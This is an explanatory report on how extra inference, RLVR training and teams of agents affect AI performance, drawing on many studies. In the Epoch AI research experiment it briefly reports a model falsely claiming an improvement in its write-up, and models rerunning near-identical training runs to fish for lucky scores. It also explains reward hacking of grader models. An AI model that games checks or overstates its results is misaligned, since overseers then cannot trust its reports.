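More time helps most when the agent can use it to learn something. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.18 with the usual 45 minutes and 0.54 with 180. The agent could not work out a task's difficulty by reasoning alone, so it had to let the other model try the task, see how often it succeeded, and adjust the task.

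Companies now sell models with several effort settings, which control how long the model thinks. ARC Prize, a nonprofit organization that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, notes on its *Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as thinking time grows. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores and total costs for one model:

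| Effort setting | Model keeps only its own notes | Software also preserves its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Unusually, higher effort cost less here, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. The software around the model had a larger effect than the effort setting. Preserving the model's reasoning between moves raised the score at maximum effort from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third, without changing the model's weights.

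### Buying more attempts or a better model

In 2024, running a cheap model several times could fix more software faults, for less money, than running an expensive one once. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per fault with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 29.6% of the faults in a benchmark for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek figure counts a fault as fixed if any of the five repairs passed the benchmark's tests, but a programmer with a new fault may not yet have a test to show which repair works.

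Yang and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in October 2026 and counted the cost of every model call, including those used to choose among the answers. On 60 hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77% with one answer, at 5.1 cents per problem. Producing three answers and judging them raised this to 87%, at 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% with one answer, at 10.3 cents, so it was both more accurate and cheaper than three answers from DeepSeek. The size of the gain from extra attempts is uncertain because it amounts to six problems and each method was run only once per problem.

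Price partly explains the difference from 2024. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 24 times as much as one with the DeepSeek model, but an answer from Opus 5.5 costs only about twice as much as one from Flash. At that ratio, one answer from the better model is cheaper than three from Flash.

Extra inference helped even less with everyday tasks in apps, such as sending messages or making payments, where an agent can't simply undo a mistake. Flash completed 49% of them in one attempt, 51% when it drafted several plans first, and 34% when it stopped every two steps to review its own work. Opus completed 92.5%.

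### A large budget without a discovery

Research is a harder test, because an agent has to find an idea and then find out whether it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which two models tried to invent a better way to train language models. Each could use 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, but had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

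GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but it doesn't account for how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, despite the claim in its write-up that it had.

Both models also used computing to repeat nearly identical training runs and keep the better results. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Because scores vary by chance between such runs, the score was a faulty checker, and more attempts made a lucky pass more likely. Owen and Bye had to examine the work by hand to remove these false gains.

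Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still did not match its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. But Epoch AI tested only one invention with one budget, 3,000 hours of chip time, so the experiment doesn't show how much 30,000 hours would have improved the results.

### Work that has no checker

Almost all these experiments use tasks with known answers or automatic tests, because otherwise nobody could grade thousands of attempts. Much paid work has neither, and AISI suspects that the gains may be weaker where feedback is "absent, delayed, or noisy". For example, a company that asks for a marketing plan may not find out for a year whether the plan was good, and by then many other things will have affected sales.

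Epoch AI has tried to test models on work of this kind, using its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met about 65% of the grading criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index, met the standard expected of an employee. These tests compare models rather than amounts of inference, so they do not show whether more attempts would help.

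When people have to check the attempts, their time can cost far more than the computing. Suppose each attempt at a report costs 10 cents and has a 2% chance of being good enough, and a manager needs five minutes to judge each one. On average, the manager has to read 50 reports to find a good one. The computing costs $5, but the reading takes more than four hours, and the manager might have been able to write the report in that time.

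## Controlled experiments: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A user who needs 50 attempts to get one good answer pays for all 50 every time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) moves such attempts into training, so copies of the trained model succeed more often on the first try. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. Developers have since used it to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3.

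### One training step

The developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or with a version that can already follow instructions. The developer also needs a collection of problems whose answers a program can check. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model makes several separate attempts, called rollouts, at each problem.
2. A verifier checks each rollout and gives it a reward, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
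3. The training software compares each reward with the average for that problem's group of rollouts.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.

The next step begins with the new weights. In a common version of the method, called GRPO, the size of each adjustment depends on the rollout's advantage:

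advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. The same sum for other groups gives:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
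|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on the weights. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so training reinforces every token in a correct rollout equally, including mistakes that didn't affect the answer. Training therefore needs many rollouts to distinguish steps that help from steps that just happen to appear in correct rollouts.

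### Rollouts are inference

Even a small experiment uses a lot of inference. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 7,500 mathematics problems. They ran 140 steps, each with 1,024 problems and eight rollouts per problem, for a total of about 1.15 million rollouts. If the average rollout had 1,000 tokens, a single copy of the model generating 35 tokens per second would have taken about a year to produce them, while a thousand copies running in parallel would have taken about nine hours.

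There is a limit to how much extra copies can shorten training, because each step has to wait for the previous one to update the weights. The longest rollouts in this experiment had about 3,000 tokens, which take nearly a minute and a half to write at 35 tokens per second. At that speed, 140 steps could take more than three hours no matter how many copies ran. If each rollout were a five-hour programming job, 140 steps would take 29 days. For jobs that long, making each copy faster helps more than adding copies. Developers can start new rollouts before the last update is finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

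Extra copies are most useful on hard problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI says in *RL for LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used groups of 16 rollouts. When a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, a group of that size contains at least one correct answer 28% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of eight and 73% for a group of 64. Cheap inference therefore lets a developer train on problems from which the model would otherwise learn almost nothing.

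The developer pays for the rollouts once, and every copy of the new model has the improvement. If training raises the chance of success on a type of problem from 2% to 50%, a user needs two attempts on average instead of 50. The user also has far fewer answers to check, because the verifier did most of the checking during training.

### New ability, or easier access to old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or just makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) started this debate by comparing base models with the same models after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when both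 had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves problem A 60% of the time and problem B never. Its average success rate with one attempt has risen from 5% to 30%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

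Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. They also found, on only two problems, that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions and so could plausibly have written them itself. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly found that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' tests, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend that range.

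One reply is that a base model with hundreds of attempts sometimes gets the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and by this measure RLVR helped at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions. On the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve, the base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck explains little of the result there, but it could explain more on harder benchmarks, where Yue and colleagues checked only a handful of problems. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where it is hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

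Chen and colleagues give a better explanation. If one rollout in eight is correct, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around 12%, and it would almost certainly solve that problem in 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot increase the number of problems the model can solve, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. Standard RLVR consists mostly of this kind of training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the average score on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

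When Chen and colleagues followed individual problems, they found some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and the trained model could solve. A larger number went the other way, so the total fell. They then trained only on groups in which every rollout had failed. These groups teach nothing under the formula above, so they gave each failure a fixed penalty instead, which makes the model less likely to repeat its usual wrong answers. The share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their final method gives most weight to such groups and little or none to problems the model already solves:

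| Training method | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high school students, amounts to three problems out of 30, so it is better evidence that performance improved than of how much it improved.

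Other researchers have proposed ways for RLVR to produce abilities that the base model lacks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes simple skills reliable enough to combine into long chains that the base model never completes. This is plausible because errors compound across steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts, but at 98% per step it finishes about two times in three. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that every rollout fails on the problems that most need new reasoning, and proposes a curriculum to get around this.

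Studies of the models' internal workings don't settle the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings can be true because they concern different aspects of the models.

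*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that the effect of RLVR depends on the task. RLVR makes a model more consistent on tasks where it already succeeds, and may teach it something new on tasks near the limit of its ability. This fits most of the evidence above, but that evidence comes mainly from short problems and models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Leading companies train much larger models on long tasks that involve tools, and Yue and colleagues themselves thought that more training and longer interaction might produce new abilities.

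The dispute matters less to people who use a model than to people predicting how far RLVR can go. Few users can make 256 attempts and check them all perfectly, so a model that succeeds on the first attempt is much more useful to them. If raw intelligence means performance with a small amount of inference, RLVR raises it whichever side is right. But if RLVR only improves access to abilities the base model already has, developers will need better pretraining once the trained model can reliably do everything its base model could occasionally do. They were not close to that point in 2025. Across the six versions of RLVR that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's success rate with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's with 256.

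### How much of the gain is longer reasoning?

RLVR also changes how much a model writes. Brown notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers got longer as they got more accurate during training. A reasoning model therefore benefits from both better weights and more inference on each question.

In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to work out how much of a model's improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer reasoning. He compared test results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the version of Sonnet 3.5 that came before it, assuming that Anthropic had made the newer model by giving the older one more reinforcement learning. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the older model fell below that line. The gap shows how much better the newer model is when both use the same number of tokens. Ord attributed the rest of the improvement to longer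 reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (practice contest problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. An earlier analysis by two Epoch AI researchers attributed about half of the gain to training. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off, but Sonnet 3.7's answers were still about twice as long, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from extra inference.

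The percentages are easy to overinterpret because the gain from longer reasoning needed both the training and the tokens, so one could reasonably credit it to either. The older model could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because it lacked the reinforcement learning that taught the newer model to use that much text productively. Ord's calculation does establish that users must pay for long answers to get most of the improvement on these tests.

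Anthropic may also have changed more than the reinforcement learning between the two releases. If the newer model had better pretraining, that would account for some of the small gain at equal length and strengthen Ord's conclusion. But the older model was a finished product rather than a raw base model, so the comparison leaves out the gains from any reinforcement learning it had already received, which would understate the value of reinforcement learning. And we cannot infer from one pair of early models from one company what share of the gains comes from longer reasoning in the models of late 2026.

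### What ten times more reinforcement learning buys

Ord then used two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate the return on further reinforcement learning. The charts show o1's score on AIME problems. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning a hundredfold raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while increasing the compute for inference a hundredfold raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so 10 times as much reinforcement learning has about the same effect as √10, or roughly 3, times as much inference. Ord found similar ratios when he compared o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5, but those models may have differed in other ways too.

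Scaling up reinforcement learning was very cost-effective at first. If it accounts for 1% of a model's training cost, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%, and the developer gets the same benefit as from tripling inference, without paying for extra inference on every question. When reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point.

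Ord also estimated that it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from one generation of GPT to the next. This figure is much less reliable. It assumes that 100 times more pretraining gives the same improvement as 1,000 times more inference, and then squares the 1,000. If matching a tenfold increase in inference took 1.5 tenfold increases in reinforcement learning instead of two, the answer would be about 30,000.

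The slope may also depend on how developers train the model. DeepSeek-R1's answers, for example, lengthened steadily during training, so later steps took more computing than earlier ones. If the length of each rollout grows in proportion to the number of steps, a hundred times the computing allows only ten times the steps. That alone would halve the gain from each tenfold increase in computing, though developers could avoid some of the loss by controlling the length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) reports experiments on this question that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. It found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as training grows, and that different training recipes level off at different heights. A slope measured on one company's early recipe is therefore weak evidence about later recipes.

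AI companies can also train the next model on the results of long reasoning, so that its users get some of the benefit without paying for that reasoning. Yue and colleagues' distillation result came from a small model trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. That model still reasons at length, but each of its tokens is much cheaper. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the cost they have removed this way.

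Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view to Ord. A commenter on it suggests testing whether the inference cost of the longest jobs agents can do doubles faster than the length of those jobs. If both double at the same rate, the cost of replacing an hour of human work stays constant.

### Pretraining speeds up again

Ord's argument was so pessimistic partly because he believed pretraining had stalled, which left reinforcement learning and inference as the main ways to turn more computing into better AI. OpenAI's record now shows that this was roughly true of its models when he wrote, but stopped being true a few months later.

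*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, reports how well OpenAI's base models predict text, measured by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines this as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. Lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 40% and 47% for the correct token. OpenAI reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, although the difference in scores looks small.

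In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one year at the new rate.

Evidence from 2023 to 2025 suggests that most progress came after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 predicts text little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, but o3 also writes far more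 before it answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much everything after pretraining contributed to progress in 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, while the best open models gained 13.3 points a year. By this estimate, about half of the progress would have continued if pretraining loss had not improved. That half includes gains from both reinforcement learning and using more compute at inference, and this share may differ at the leading companies.

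The acceleration at OpenAI has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, some of the speed comes from catching up and may not last. Ord suspects that OpenAI's way of measuring the loss distorts the curve, because the test text came from OpenAI's own code and recent models train on more code than older ones did. Ivanov's results for open models were about the same on code, web pages and other text, which makes this worry less serious.

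The chart also doesn't show how much computing each model used. Ord has said that his claim was about the benefit of adding chips, not about better methods, so an improvement in methods would not contradict it. Better data may have been one such improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data cut the computing needed to reach the same ability to a twelfth, while the newer model designs and training methods cut it to a bit more than a quarter.

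Either way, longer reasoning can no longer be the main explanation for recent progress. A better base model improves answers at every reasoning length. It also helps reinforcement learning, because fewer groups of rollouts fail entirely.

Reinforcement learning could still have produced sudden gains of its own. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, each company sped up once, and it would be a mistake to expect another such increase every year.

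### Why code and mathematics improve first

RLVR needs checks that are automatic, fast and hard to game. Chen and colleagues' experiment used 1.15 million rollouts to train one small model once. If people had judged the rollouts and spent five minutes on each, they would have needed about 96,000 hours, or 48 years of full-time work. A program can compare an answer with the correct one in a fraction of a second. Developers have mostly used mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests because these are plentiful.

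Simple checks do not work for most other tasks. A developer can use another model to grade the rollouts instead, but the model in training may find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. More rollouts make this worse because they give the model more chances to find a flaw in the grader. Training then makes answers that exploit the flaw more common in every copy of the model.

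Automatic checking does not guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI ability started to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, in which models must submit working code in at most five attempts, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers had not trained models for such conditions. If this is right, gains from RLVR depend on whether someone has built a training environment similar to the task, even within programming.

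This gives a rough guide to which work AI will automate first. How easily a computer can check the result of a task and how often a model can practice it matter more than how hard the task is for people. People need years of education to prove theorems in a form that a computer can check, but a model can attempt such proofs thousands of times a day without harming anyone. Calming an angry customer takes much less education, but no program can reliably tell whether the customer will come back. A drug trial gives a clear answer, but only after months and at great expense, so running thousands of copies of a model hardly speeds up its learning.

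The same distinction applies to tasks within a job. A test can show that a program gives the right output, but not that other programmers will find it easy to maintain or that it was worth building. RLVR should therefore automate writing and fixing well-specified code before it automates deciding what to build. In accounting, software can check that the figures in two ledgers match, but it cannot easily check advice on whether to buy a competitor.

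Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with simple checks. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with a researcher who works on the later stages of training at OpenAI, describes a move from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility". Simulators, detailed grading guides and records of finished work can provide rewards for tasks without an answer key, though less reliably. Building a training environment for these tasks is expensive. Companies therefore have most reason to build one for work that very large numbers of people do in much the same way, such as bookkeeping or customer support, and least reason for a job that only a few hundred people in the world do.

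## Controlled experiments: one agent against a team of agents

In the experiments described so far, copies of a model each attempted a problem without seeing the others' work. Copies can also divide a job among themselves. A team of agents can finish sooner than a single agent and often gives better answers. But it also uses much more computing, so a better answer doesn't by itself show that working together helped.

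### How a team works

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude a research feature that uses a team of agents to answer long questions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that a lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents and gives each a different part of the question. The subagents search the web at the same time and return only their main findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to start more subagents. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

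Each subagent has its own context, meaning the text it has read and written. A team can therefore read far more than would fit in one agent's context, but a subagent knows only what the lead has told it. In an early version, the lead gave vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips. One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead also has to wait for the slowest subagent before continuing.

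### Why equal budgets matter

A team can do better than a single agent for three reasons. Its members work at the same time, so the user waits less. They usually use more tokens in total, which often improves results even for a single agent. The team structure itself may also help, because each subagent can concentrate on one part of the job and agents can catch one another's mistakes.

Suppose one agent scores 50% with a million tokens, and a team of five agents scores 60% with a million tokens each. A single agent with five million tokens might also have scored 60%, and so might the best of five separate attempts. We can attribute the gain to the team's organization only if the team still scores higher when both sides have the same total token budget.

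Researchers also have to decide what to hold equal. A comparison at equal cost can give a different result from a comparison at equal tokens, because subagents may run on a cheaper model. Noam Brown argues that the right test is to plot a system's score against both the computing and the time it uses.

### When more agents stop saving time

How much time a team saves depends mainly on how much of the job its members can do at once. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on programming jobs with 20 parts each. In some jobs 18 parts were independent, while in others 16 depended on one another. Teams gained most on the independent parts, and Amdahl's law gave a good upper limit on their speedup. On the most serial jobs, teams with assigned tasks were on average only 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used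 5.83 times as many tokens.

Teams that divided the work among themselves did worse. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams whose tasks the researchers had assigned. Agents overwrote each other's files or started on a part before the parts it depended on were ready, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. However, agents that chose their own tasks could take over unfinished work, so they spent less time waiting for a slow agent.

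A simple calculation shows how coordination limits a team. Imagine a job that takes one agent ten hours. Two of those hours (20%) are serial, and a team can divide the other eight evenly. Suppose each added agent costs half an hour (5%) in explaining, waiting and merging. With *n* agents, the job takes

hours = 2 + 8/*n* + 0.5 × (*n* − 1)

| Agents | Hours if coordination were free | Hours with coordination |
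|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 10 |

The fourth agent saves 40 minutes of work and adds 30 minutes of coordination. The fifth saves only 24 minutes and adds another 30, so a team of four finishes fastest. Ten agents take longer than four, and sixteen take as long as one agent working alone.

In general, the best team size is the square root of the divisible hours divided by the coordination hours per agent, here √(8/0.5) = 4. Cutting coordination time per agent a hundredfold therefore raises the best size only tenfold, to 40. For 1,000 agents to be the best size, each agent could add no more than about 0.03 seconds of coordination. One lead cannot brief a thousand agents in turn that quickly, so very large teams need several layers of leads, or members that hardly communicate.

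Running many subagents at once also doesn't guarantee time savings. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained K2.5 specifically to divide work. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reinforcement learning updated only the lead agent, while the subagents' weights stayed fixed. This avoided the problem of working out which agent deserved credit for a right answer. The lead earned a reward for good results. Early in training, it also earned a smaller reward for starting subagents, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself. Another small reward, for subagents that finished their tasks, was meant to discourage it from starting many useless ones just to collect rewards.

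Moonshot limited critical steps rather than the team's total steps. At each stage, the critical steps are the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the lead takes one step and three subagents take 10, 20 and 60, the stage counts as 61 critical steps, although the team took 91 in total. Splitting the longest task into two equal halves would cut the critical steps to 31, but splitting the shortest would not reduce them. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the trained team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

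### How much of the gain comes from extra tokens

Moonshot's team of agents also outscored a single agent. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information online, the team scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. But the single agent failed automatically whenever a task outgrew its context. When it could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, so this simple fix would have produced 14 of the 18 points. The remaining gain may come from extra inference, since the lead agent could take only 15 steps but each subagent could take 100.

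A team of Anthropic's models, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the task and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

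The team was expensive to run. Anthropic found that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams of agents about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of the BrowseComp benchmark, differences in token use explained 80% of the variation in scores. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

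The 80% figure and the team's 90.2% gain come from different tests, so they don't show that tokens explain 80% of the gain. A correlation between tokens and scores also doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with four times as many tokens. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. This is plausible because a single agent often cannot make use of a large number of tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, for example, some single agents kept resubmitting the same answer. Starting subagents with fresh contexts may avoid this problem, even if the subagents never help one another.

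Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without checking them.
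- In a centralized team, a lead assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has a lead, but its members can also talk directly.

The experiment ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, for 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents had the same budget for reasoning. For each test, the table shows the relative change in score from the single agent to the best and worst team designs.

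| Test | Single agent's score | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (typed commands) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

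Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tests and designs. The financial questions suited a team because one agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, only the agent that crafted the wall did necessary work. One other agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

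Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable finding, but on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 63%, decentralized teams still did better.

Coordination took up much of the teams' effort. A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning and response per task, an independent team 11, a centralized team 28 and a hybrid team 44. The number of turns grew faster than team size, and doubling the number of agents multiplied it by about 3.3. With a fixed budget, each agent can therefore do less reasoning as the team grows.

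Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times, because a lead can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of extra wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, centralized teams on 54% and single agents on 53%. Checking by a lead seems to help, but the difference in failure rates is much smaller than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

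The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, extra inference may account for some of the gain on financial questions, and the losses on other tests are worse than they appear. The reasoning budgets were also tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. Agents now often use millions, so the experiment may understate what a team can do when every member has enough tokens to finish its part.

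Tran and Kiela (2026) made a similar comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require combining several facts. With at most 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a single agent averaged 41.8%, while the best of five team designs, in which agents debated, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the difference almost disappeared, with the single agent averaging 42.6% and the best team 42.3%.

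Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, which implies that an agent's summary of a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself. An agent that made perfect use of the original text would therefore never gain from reading another agent's summary instead. Real models, however, use text imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team whose members worked in sequence beat the single agent. This supports the idea that teams help when a single agent would have to work through a lot of misleading text. The questions did not involve tools, so the result may not apply to agents that browse or write code.

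Results for newer models on larger jobs are similar. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol built whole software projects, either alone or with a team of usually about seven to ten subagents. The subagents improved the score slightly at several times the cost. At equal cost, the team did not score higher than the single agent on either test. In all three generations of models studied, subagents helped more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

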